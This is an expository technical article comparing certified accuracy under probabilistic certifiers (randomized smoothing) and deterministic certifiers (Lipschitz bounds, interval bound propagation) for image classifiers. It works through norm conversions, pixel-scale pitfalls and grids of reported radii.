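# Comparing certified accuracy between probabilistic and deterministic certifiers

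## What certified accuracy means for each kind of certifier

Certified accuracy measures how well an image classifier withstands small changes to its input. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that computes a score for each class in a fixed list and assigns the picture to the class with the highest score. Networks that label ordinary photographs very well often fail on photographs that someone has deliberately altered. An attacker who can compute how the scores respond to each pixel can usually find an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice that makes the network choose a wrong class.

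Testing a classifier against known attacks gives weak evidence of robustness, because a better attack may succeed where those failed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network and an image of a handwritten eight. A standard gradient-based attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts could not fool the network, but an exhaustive search within the same limit on the size of the change found an altered eight that the network labels as a two.

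A certifier tries to prove that no perturbation up to a certain size changes a classifier's prediction for an image, whereas an attack searches for a perturbation that does. A deterministic certifier uses no random sampling, so its certificates are always true if the programmer implemented the method correctly. A probabilistic certifier relies on estimates from random noise, and each certificate has a probability of at most α of being false, where the user chooses α in advance. Papers on both kinds report certified accuracy, and many put the two figures in one table.

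### Perturbations, radii and a small example

A classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, and a perturbation is a list of the same length that an attacker adds to it. A norm measures the size of the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The norm ball of radius r around an image x contains all images within distance r of x. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 on the 0 to 255 scale, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand by 8 each.

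A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same under every perturbation up to a certain size, called the certified radius, which is measured in a stated norm and pixel scale. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, this proves that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. A network can have a large certified radius on an image that it confidently misclassifies. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of all test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certifier proves stability within a stated radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the system being certified labels correctly, with or without a certificate.

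The table shows an example with ten invented images. The margin is the gap between the highest and second highest scores. For the type of network used here, the certified ℓ2 radius equals the margin divided by the square root of 2.

| Image | Label correct? | Margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2.40 | 1.70 |
| 2 | yes | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| 3 | yes | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| 4 | yes | 0.95 | 0.67 |
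| 5 | yes | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 7 | yes | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 8 | yes | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 9 | no | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| 10 | no | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Eight of the ten labels are correct, so clean accuracy is 80%. At a radius of 0.5, images 1 to 5 are both correctly labeled and stable, so certified accuracy is 50%. Image 9 is also stable at that radius, but it doesn't count because its label is wrong. At a radius of 1.0, only images 1 and 2 still count, so certified accuracy is 20%. At radius 0, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy. Because certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, a reported value can't be interpreted without its radius.

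Image 6 may well be safe at 0.5, but the certifier has failed to prove it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which the prediction is correct and in fact cannot change. It depends on the certifier as well as on the network, and Gowal and colleagues remark that the figure for one network varies greatly with the verification method. Like many papers on verification, theirs reports the verified error rate, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Their error rate of 67.96% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is a certified accuracy of 32.04%.

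### The Lipschitz certificate

A Lipschitz constant is a cap on how fast a function can change. Let F be the function that maps an image to its list of scores. F has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm if moving the input by a distance t never moves the list of scores by more than L·t. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) turned this cap into a certificate by bounding how quickly a perturbation can reduce the margin.

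Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation of length t. To change the prediction, the attacker must bring the top score down and some other score up until they meet. Let a be the fall and b the rise. The scores as a whole move by at most L·t, so a² + b² can be at most (L·t)². Under that limit the sum a + b, which is the amount the margin loses, is largest when the two are equal, at L·t/√2 each. The margin M therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·t. More classes do not help the attacker, because the highest of the rival scores cannot rise by more than the largest rise of any one of them. The prediction holds for every perturbation shorter than

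R = M / (√2 · L).

If the two highest scores for image 3 in the table are 3.1 and 1.9, and the network has L = 1, the margin is 1.2 and the certified radius is 1.2/1.414, about 0.85. At that distance, the top score could fall by 0.6 and the other could rise by 0.6, making both 2.5. With the same margins and L = 2, every radius in the table would halve, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would fall from 50% to 20%.

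The difficulty is finding a tight bound on L. A network is a chain of layers, and the product of the layers' own constants is a valid upper bound for the whole network. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the layer can stretch any input. For ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, it is 1. The product is usually far too high because the directions in which successive layers stretch most seldom line up. For a network without any special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the product gave a certificate about 40 times smaller than the network's true constant would have given. This factor is rough because they had to estimate the true constant from the steepest gradients they found.

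Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid the problem by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product of the constants is then also at most 1, and training can focus on enlarging the margins. Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 on that image, but the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. The certificate takes a single run of the network and gives a radius directly.

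### Bound propagation

In bound propagation, by contrast, the user first fixes a radius ε, and the method returns "verified" or "unknown" for that radius alone. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, each pixel value x becomes the interval from x − ε to x + ε, which covers every perturbation in an ℓ∞ ball. The method then passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and offset b, the vector of midpoints μ becomes Wμ + b, and the vector of half-widths r becomes |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, applying the function to both ends of the interval is enough. The final layer gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's score. If the correct class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound, no perturbation in the ball can change the label. Gowal and colleagues estimate that this takes about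 as much computation as running the network twice.

The intervals can be wider than the true ranges, as a toy network with one pixel x shows. Let x be 0.5, the score of the correct class 2x, and the score of the only other class x + 0.3. With ε = 0.1, the correct class scores between 0.8 and 1.2 and the other between 0.7 and 0.9. The ranges overlap, so the result is "unknown". But the prediction is safe, because the difference between the scores is x − 0.3, which never falls below 0.1 in this ball. The method misses this because it bounds each score separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same pixel. With ε = 0.05, the ranges are 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.75 to 0.85, and the method verifies the image. Gowal and colleagues recover part of the lost precision by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of the scores, which would verify the toy example at ε = 0.1.

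More elaborate verifiers return fewer unknowns but take more computing time. The CROWN family of methods carries linear bounds through the network instead of plain intervals. If these bounds are still too loose, a verifier can use branch-and-bound. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how this method splits the problem into cases, such as a given ReLU unit being active or inactive, and recomputes the bounds for each. The verifier keeps splitting until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes. However early it stops, it never returns "verified" for a false property.

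### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with another one that is easier to certify. Start from any network f, the base classifier. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of x, and look at the label f gives to the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g outputs the class that f returns with the highest probability over all such noise:

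g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c).

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues turns these probabilities into a radius. Suppose that f gives class A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is at least p_B. Then g outputs A for every perturbation whose ℓ2 norm is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be a network of any size or design.

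The proof is short when there are only two classes. Noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and a perturbation of length t shifts the whole cloud by t. We know only that f gives label A to at least a share p_A of the original cloud, and we need the smallest share of the shifted cloud that could then get label A. The worst f assigns A where the original cloud is dense compared with the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of the shift, so the worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, guarantees that no other f meeting the same condition gives A a smaller share of the shifted cloud.

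That boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations ahead of the old centre. The shift reduces this distance by t/σ standard deviations, so the share of the new cloud with label A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ). This bound stays above one half when t is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is the theorem's formula with p_B = 1 − p_A. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the cloud with label A, so g's label does not change. A perturbation of length 0.7 could reduce that share to 45%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight, meaning that for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same two probabilities has a smoothed version that changes its label.

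Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certificates both divide a margin by a rate of change. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents smoothing as a Lipschitz method, since Φ⁻¹(p_A), as a function of the image, has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier. Brau and colleagues derive the radius of Cohen and colleagues from this in one line. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). The first term can fall at a rate of 1/σ while the second rises at the same rate, so the margin can shrink at a rate of 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R. A Lipschitz-bounded network computes its margin in one run, but a smoothed classifier's margin depends on probabilities that no one can calculate exactly when f is a neural network, so they have to be estimated by sampling.

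### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues give a procedure, CERTIFY, that produces a class and a radius from a finite number of noisy copies. Its inputs are the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the image x, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and the permitted failure probability α. It runs as follows:

1. Make n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each, and count how often each class appears.
2. Take the most frequent class as a guess at the output of g.
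3. Make n fresh noisy copies, run f on them, and count again.
4. From the number of times the guessed class appears among the n copies, compute a lower bound on its true probability p_A, one that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
5. If the bound is above 1/2, return the guessed class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound).
6. Otherwise abstain, which means returning neither a class nor a radius.

The experiments in the paper mostly use n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. The first round of sampling guesses the most probable class, and the second estimates a lower bound on that class's probability. If one round did both, the procedure would pick the class with the highest count, which may be high by chance, and then treat that count as an unbiased sample. Step 3 avoids this by drawing fresh copies after the guess is fixed. If the guess is wrong, CERTIFY will usually abstain, because a class that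 is not the most probable one will rarely have a lower bound above 1/2.

Step 4 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. For example, let n = 1,000, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. If f returns the guessed class 900 times, the bound is about 0.867 and the radius is 0.56, although a true p_A of 0.9 would justify 0.64. If f returns the guessed class 520 times, the bound is about 0.47 and CERTIFY abstains, even though f returned that class more than half the time.

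The theorem allows a separate bound p_B for the runner-up, but step 5 of CERTIFY simplifies this by setting p_B to 1 minus the bound on p_A, as if all the remaining probability belonged to one class. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of it does, so the loss in radius is usually small. But with exact probabilities of 0.9 for the top class and 0.05 for the runner-up, and σ = 0.5, the full formula gives a radius of 0.73 and the simplified one gives 0.64.

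With probability at least 1 − α over the random noise, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius R, then g outputs that class everywhere within R of x. Certified accuracy in the strict sense would count the test images on which g is correct and stable at radius r, but nobody can observe that count. Cohen and colleagues instead report approximate certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius of at least r, with no correction for certificates that may be false. An image on which g is wrong or unstable enters the count with probability at most α. An image on which g is stable may also be left out because n is too small, and the probability of that error has no similar bound.

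### Where the two figures part ways

A Lipschitz bound or a verifier's proof applies to the network that runs, leaving aside rounding and programming errors, whereas CERTIFY's proof applies to g, an ideal classifier defined by exact probabilities. In practice, a second sampling procedure called PREDICT approximates g, and it can abstain on some inputs. CERTIFY's proof also does not cover the base classifier f, so an attacker may easily fool f on an image for which CERTIFY has returned a large radius.

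The guarantees also differ in strength. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, evaluates deterministic and probabilistic methods separately because their certificates have different semantics. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a large Lipschitz-bounded network, judges that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. That objection matters more when someone must rely on a single certificate than when results are averaged over thousands of images, as they are in certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues plotted the approximate certified accuracy of smoothing against the exact certified accuracy of a deterministic method, and noted the difference in the caption.

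CERTIFY and Lipschitz certificates both give a radius for each image, so one pass over the test set gives a model's certified accuracy at every radius. A verifier tests one radius at a time, so plotting the full curve of certified accuracy against radius requires running it again for each radius, or using binary search to find the largest radius it can prove for each image.

Two published certified accuracies may also differ mainly because of the networks rather than the certifiers. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation (2025)* controls for this by applying both kinds of certificate to one Lipschitz-bounded network that labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did, which made it about 2,000 times slower on images of 128 by 128 pixels. This result is for a network built to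 have a good Lipschitz bound. Smoothing can also use unconstrained networks, which may be more accurate to begin with, and an experiment on a shared network does not measure that advantage.

Anyone who sets a smoothing figure beside a deterministic one therefore has to settle the following:

1. The norm, the pixel scale and the radius. Gaussian smoothing yields ℓ2 radii, while interval bounds start from an ℓ∞ ball.
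2. The confidence level α and the number of noisy copies n, which determine how far the bound on p_A falls below the observed frequency.
3. The treatment of images on which CERTIFY abstains or a verifier ends with "unknown".
4. The clean accuracy of the system that carries the certificate, and whether every point on a curve belongs to the same model.
5. The step from a count of certified images to a figure for the test set, with an allowance for certificates that may be false.
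6. The validity of each certificate, since a programming error can void a deterministic proof too.
7. The training data, the size of the network and the computing cost on each side.

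## Matching the norm, the pixel scale and the radius

Every certified accuracy refers to a set of perturbations. The norm determines its shape, the pixel scale its unit of length, and the radius its size. Two certified accuracies measure the same thing only if all three match. Some mismatches can be removed by arithmetic conversion, but this often weakens one side's result much more than the other's.

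### Converting a radius from one norm to the other

Gaussian smoothing and most Lipschitz-bounded networks certify ℓ2 balls, while bound propagation usually certifies ℓ∞ balls. In three dimensions, an ℓ2 ball is a round ball and an ℓ∞ ball is a cube. An ℓ2 certificate protects against an ℓ∞-bounded attacker if the cube fits inside the ball.

The corners of the cube lie farthest from its centre. At a corner, the attacker has changed each of the d pixel values by the full amount ε, so the perturbation has length √(d·ε²), or ε·√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius

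ε = r / √d.

For a colour image, d is width × height × 3. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so √d is 55.4. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to two levels on the 0 to 255 scale. To cover all such shifts, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 2/255 × 55.4 = 0.435. The table gives the ℓ2 radius needed for other cases.

| Input size | d | √d | ℓ2 radius for ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ2 radius for ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 radius for ℓ∞ 8/255 |
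|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.217 | 0.435 | 1.74 |
| 64 × 64 (reduced ImageNet) | 12,288 | 110.9 | 0.435 | 0.869 | 3.48 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 388.0 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to certify 12% of ImageNet test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255.

For the reverse conversion, from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, the largest ball that fits inside a cube of ℓ∞ radius ε also has radius ε, because an attacker can reach the nearest face by changing a single value by ε. An ℓ∞ certificate of 2/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, or 0.0078, whatever the size of the image. The 32.04% certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues obtained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 converts to the same accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.031. The smallest nonzero radius in the CIFAR-10 table of Cohen and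 colleagues is 0.25, about eight times as large.

Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ penalises smoothing and ℓ2 Lipschitz networks, and converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 penalises bound propagation. On CIFAR-10, converting an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to ℓ∞ and back reduces it to 0.031, a loss by a factor of 55. The loss depends on the norm of the original certificate, not on random sampling, so a deterministic ℓ2 network loses as much as a smoothed classifier.

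For many pairs of published radii in different norms, neither perturbation set contains the other. On CIFAR-10, for example, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.25 includes a change of 63 levels to one pixel value, which an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 excludes. The ℓ∞ ball includes a change of two levels to every value, which has an ℓ2 norm of 0.435 and so lies outside the ℓ2 ball. A certified accuracy of 60% in one norm and 50% in the other would therefore not show which classifier is more robust.

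The cleanest solution is to choose the norm first and certify both systems directly in it, which some deterministic methods allow. Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, train networks to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the perturbation ball. They derive the bound for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with their ℓ2 networks.

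### Smoothing results converted to ℓ∞

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead converted smoothing results to ℓ∞ in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. Their own method, SortNet, is a deterministic network with a bounded Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm. Its certified radius is M/(2L) rather than M/(√2·L), because an ℓ∞ bound on the scores allows a perturbation of size t to lower the top score by L·t and also raise a rival score by the full L·t.

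In an appendix, they collected the best smoothing results they knew of for CIFAR-10, each certified at an ℓ2 radius of ε√d. The table compares these with the better of their two deterministic models at each radius. The deterministic figures are medians of eight training runs.

| ℓ∞ radius | Smoothing, converted: clean | Smoothing, converted: certified | SortNet models: clean | SortNet models: certified |
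|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 78.8% | 62.6% | 67.6% | 56.5% |
| 8/255 | 52.3% | 25.2% | 54.5% | 40.1% |

At 2/255, smoothing leads by about six points even though the conversion puts it at a disadvantage. At 8/255, it trails by about fifteen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that smoothing is competitive at the small radius and cannot achieve "non-trivial performance" when the radius is relatively large. That wording is harsh for a certified accuracy of 25.2% on a ten-class problem, where guessing gives 10%. The best single network of Wong and colleagues, trained directly for ℓ∞, had a certified accuracy of 53.9% at 2/255 and 21.8% at 8/255. All these systems differ in architecture and training, so the gaps don't measure the certifiers alone.

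The same conversion weakens the ℓ∞ certificates of an ℓ2 Lipschitz network. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 110.9/255, slightly more than the 108/255 that Lipschitz papers commonly report. *LipNeXt* reports a highest certified accuracy of 55.8% at 108/255, for a network trained with additional synthetic images. This accuracy is also the most that conversion can certify for that network at ℓ∞ 2/255. SortNet is much less accurate on clean images but reaches 56.5% at that ℓ∞ radius because its designers built it for the ℓ∞ norm.

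Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ certificates once the radius exceeds the order of 1/√d, which is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 for ImageNet at 224 × 224. These figures are only rough scales, because the theorems do not specify the constant factor.

For Gaussian noise, the difficulty follows from Cohen and colleagues' proof that their ℓ2 radius is tight. A corner of the cube outside the ℓ2 ball lies beyond that radius, where the class probabilities alone no longer guarantee the prediction. A better conversion therefore cannot recover the loss without more information about the base classifier.

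The only remaining way to cover a larger cube is to certify a larger ball, which takes more noise or a higher p_A. With p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is 2.33σ, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 needs σ of about 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and about 5.2 on ImageNet at 224 × 224. On ImageNet, the base classifier would have to recognise photographs under noise with a standard deviation about five times the range from black to white. When Cohen and colleagues used σ = 1.00, clean accuracy on ImageNet was already down to 44%.

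Converting Gaussian certificates to ℓ∞ is still acceptable at small radii. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work with showing that converted certificates can reach state-of-the-art certified accuracy in that norm.

Deterministic networks also have trouble in ℓ∞. The SortNet paper proves a limit for standard Lipschitz networks, which alternate norm-bounded linear layers with functions applied to one value at a time, such as ReLU. For one data set whose inputs consist of d zeros and ones, and whose labels record whether all of them are ones, no such network can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 1/(2d), although another classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies a radius of 1/2 on every point. For d = 3,072 the limit is 0.04/255. SortNet avoids this limit because its neurons sort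 their inputs by size. An ℓ∞ table that includes only ℓ2 designs and standard Lipschitz networks would therefore understate what both probabilistic and deterministic certifiers can achieve.

### Standardised coordinates and raw pixels

Even within one norm, the same radius can describe perturbations of different sizes if the pixel scales differ. Training code for image classifiers usually standardises the data by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtraction leaves the distance between two images unchanged, but dividing every channel by s multiplies the distance by 1/s. If s is 0.225, a perturbation of length 0.1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale has length 0.44 in standardised coordinates.

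The ℓ2 networks of Wong and colleagues show how much the pixel scale can matter. Their preprocessing divides every channel by 0.225, and Cohen and colleagues list the released networks' three training radii as 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51. Multiplying these radii by 0.225 converts them to ordinary pixel units.

| Radius in standardised coordinates | Radius in [0, 1] pixels | In units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
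| 0.157 | 0.035 | 9/255 |
| 0.628 | 0.141 | 36/255 |
| 2.51 | 0.565 | 144/255 |

The correct pixel radius is 0.141, where the smoothed model of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25 certifies at least 61% of CIFAR-10 test images. The same model certifies 42% at a radius of 0.5 and 25% at 0.75, so someone who mistook 0.628 for the pixel radius would get a figure between those two. This mistake would understate smoothing's certified accuracy by at least 19 percentage points and so favour the deterministic network.

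The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a program adds Gaussian noise after standardising, σ and every certified radius are in standardised units, and a reader who reads them as pixel units would overstate the smoothed classifier's radii by a factor of 4.4.

In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues added the noise to the original image and then standardised the noisy image in the first layer of the base classifier f. The smoothing theorem holds for any f, so σ and the radii stay in pixel units.

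However, the networks they compared with smoothing took preprocessed data as input, so they preprocessed the images in the same way for both methods and then added the noise. In the comparison with Wong and colleagues, they used σ = 0.6 in standardised units, which is 0.135 on the pixel scale. The comparison is sound because all the curves in that plot share an axis, but the values on the axis do not match those in the paper's main tables. They explicitly warn about this in an appendix for another CIFAR-10 comparison.

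The conversion is exact for Wong and colleagues because they divide all three channels by the same number. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues divided by 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010. When the divisors differ, a ball in standardised coordinates is a slightly flattened ball in pixels. Multiplying the standardised radius by the smallest divisor, here 0.1994, gives a safe pixel radius, because a perturbation confined to that channel grows the most when divided.

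Lengths also depend on the input range, and are twice as large for values from −1 to 1 as for values from 0 to 1, and 255 times as large for values from 0 to 255. For a Lipschitz-bounded network, the bound can include the preprocessing as a layer, so that the radius formula gives pixel radii directly and no later conversion is needed. For example, division by 0.225 has Lipschitz constant 4.44, so a network with constant 1 on standardised inputs has constant 4.44 on pixels.

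### Image resolution

The meaning of an ℓ2 radius also depends on the number of pixels, which matters for ImageNet in particular because ImageNet models take inputs of different sizes. Cohen and colleagues consider shrinking an image to half its side length by averaging each 2 × 2 square of pixels. They prove that, given any smoothed classifier for the small images, one can build a smoothed classifier for the large images that makes the same predictions and has twice the certified radius.

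The construction puts the averaging step in front of the base classifier f′ for small images and doubles the noise from σ′ to 2σ′. Averaging four independent noise values with standard deviation 2σ′ gives a value with standard deviation 2σ′/√4 = σ′, so f′ receives the same distribution of noisy images as before and returns each class with the same probability. The certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), so doubling σ while p_A stays the same doubles the radius.

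The result does not depend on randomness. Averaging each 2 × 2 square of pixels reduces the ℓ2 length of a perturbation to at most half, so the averaging step has Lipschitz constant 1/2. If a deterministic network has constant 1 on the small images, adding the averaging step before it gives constant 1/2 on the large images, so its certified radii also double.

For example, a network might accept images of 112 × 112 pixels and certify 30% of them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With an averaging layer in front, it accepts images of 224 × 224 pixels and certifies 30% at a radius of 1.0. Its weights are the same and it labels the same pictures correctly. A table that omits input sizes would make the second version look twice as robust.

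An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.0, spread evenly over all pixel values, changes each value by 4.6 levels on CIFAR-10 and by 0.66 levels on ImageNet at 224 × 224. At that radius, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed models certify 22% of test images on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 37% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. The networks and training data differ, but the smaller change per pixel makes it less surprising that the figure is higher on the harder task.

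Comparing two ImageNet models at equal ℓ2 radii favours the one with the larger input. Whether to correct for this depends on which image the attacker can alter. If both systems receive the same 224 × 224-pixel photograph and one shrinks it by averaging, the shrinking step is part of that classifier, and its radii should be restated for the large photograph. Averaging over 2 × 2 squares exactly doubles the radii. For other resizing filters, the factor depends on the filter's Lipschitz constant. If the attacker alters the small image directly, the radii should not be adjusted.

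The effect disappears in ℓ∞. If four values each move by at most ε, their average also moves by at most ε, so averaging leaves an ℓ∞ radius unchanged. The conversion formula gives the same result, because doubling the side of the image doubles both the ℓ2 radius r and √d, so r/√d stays the same.

A deterministic ℓ∞ result still needs to be reported with its input size, because recognising small images is a different task. The "ImageNet" experiments on SortNet use images of 64 × 64 pixels. The larger of the two models has a clean accuracy of 14.8% and a certified accuracy of 9.4% at a radius of 1/255. Comparing those figures with a smoothed classifier's results at full resolution would count the detail lost in the smaller images against the deterministic method.

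### Two grids of radii

Papers on Lipschitz networks and papers on smoothing tend to report different ℓ2 radii. On CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt* compares two of its own networks with eight earlier Lipschitz networks from 2021 to 2025, all at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.141, 0.282 and 0.424). It uses the same radii on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Smoothing papers commonly report 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The CIFAR-10 table of Cohen and colleagues goes from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, and their ImageNet table goes from 0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.5.

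The unusual value 36/255 probably comes from the ℓ2 networks of Wong and colleagues, though this is inferred from the arithmetic and not documented. Their middle radius, 0.628, multiplied by 0.225 is 36/255, and the neighbouring radii convert to 9/255 and 144/255, a quarter and four times as much. The larger values in the Lipschitz grid, 72/255 and 108/255, are two and three times 36/255.

Each grid covers the range where its own methods do well. A Lipschitz table usually stops at 108/255, so it omits radii such as 0.75 and 1, where smoothing still certifies some images. A smoothing table with steps of 0.5 has no entry between 0 and 0.5, where all three standard Lipschitz radii fall.

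On ImageNet, the grids of radii overlap at one point. *LipNeXt* reports results at 36/255, which it describes as widely used for Lipschitz methods, and at 1, which it describes as widely used for smoothing. Because these radii are so far apart, the experimenters trained a separate model for each, setting the maximum radius in training to 1.5 times the test radius. The two versions of the largest network certified 41.2% of images at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1, respectively.

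A fair comparison therefore requires more than testing both methods at the same radius. A Lipschitz network trained for radius 36/255 would be at an avoidable disadvantage when tested at radius 1. The choice of σ matters similarly for smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the model with σ = 0.25 certifies no images at radius 1.0, while the model with σ = 0.50 certifies 22%. Each method should be free to use a different model at each radius, provided that the table identifies the model.

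### Bracketing a missing value

Suppose a Lipschitz paper reports certified accuracy at 36/255 and a smoothing paper reports it at 0 and 0.25. A single model's certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, so the missing smoothing value at 36/255 must lie between the two reported ones.

The 2019 smoothed CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 77% at radius 0 and 61% at radius 0.25, so its certified accuracy at 36/255 (about 0.14) lies between 61% and 77%. The table gives the same kind of range for every radius in the Lipschitz grid, next to the results for the larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks that *LipNeXt* trained without synthetic images.

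| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | *LipNeXt*, 256 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.141) | between 61% and 77% | 73.2% |
| 72/255 (0.282) | between 42% and 61% | 58.8% |
| 108/255 (0.424) | between 42% and 61% | 43.3% |

All three Lipschitz values fall inside the brackets, so these tables cannot establish which model certifies more images at any of the three radii. At 36/255, all ten Lipschitz networks in the comparison fall inside the 61% to 77% bracket, with values from 61.4% to 73.2%. Even for the smoothed model and *LipNeXt*, which are seven years apart, the published grid does not show which certifies more images.

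Linear interpolation between the two reported points would give the smoothed model about 68% certified accuracy at 36/255. That is only a guess, because certified accuracy need not fall linearly with the radius and may drop steeply just after 0 or just before 0.25. An interpolated value should not appear in a table beside measured ones.

A bracket can show which certifier is ahead when it lies entirely above or below the rival's value. SOC-20, a Lipschitz network from 2021, has a certified accuracy of 36.0% at 108/255, so it can have at most 36.0% at the larger radius of 0.5. The smoothed model with σ = 0.25 has 42% at 0.5 and is therefore ahead of SOC-20 there. For the larger *LipNeXt* network, the upper limit at 0.5 is 43.3%, which does not settle the comparison with 42%.

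The same reasoning bounds certified accuracy for converted norms. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 through ℓ2 requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, where the 2019 model's certified accuracy is between 42% and 61%. The 62.6% in the appendix of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues is above that range, so it must come from a better smoothed model.

Readers who have the certified radius of every test image can calculate certified accuracy at a radius the table omits, instead of only bracketing it between two listed values. In the ten-image example of the previous section, a table that listed only radii 0 and 0.25 would show 80% and 60%, so a reader would know only that the value at 36/255 (about 0.141) lies between them. With the radius of each image, the reader can count the seven correctly labelled images whose radius exceeds 0.141 and get 70%.

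For a full test set, a file with one line per image is enough. Each line needs the true label, the returned label or an abstention, and the certified radius. With this file, the norm, the pixel scale and the input size, anyone can recompute certified accuracy at any radius, convert it to ℓ∞, or rescale it from standardised units. Figures from a printed table can be converted only at the radii the table lists.

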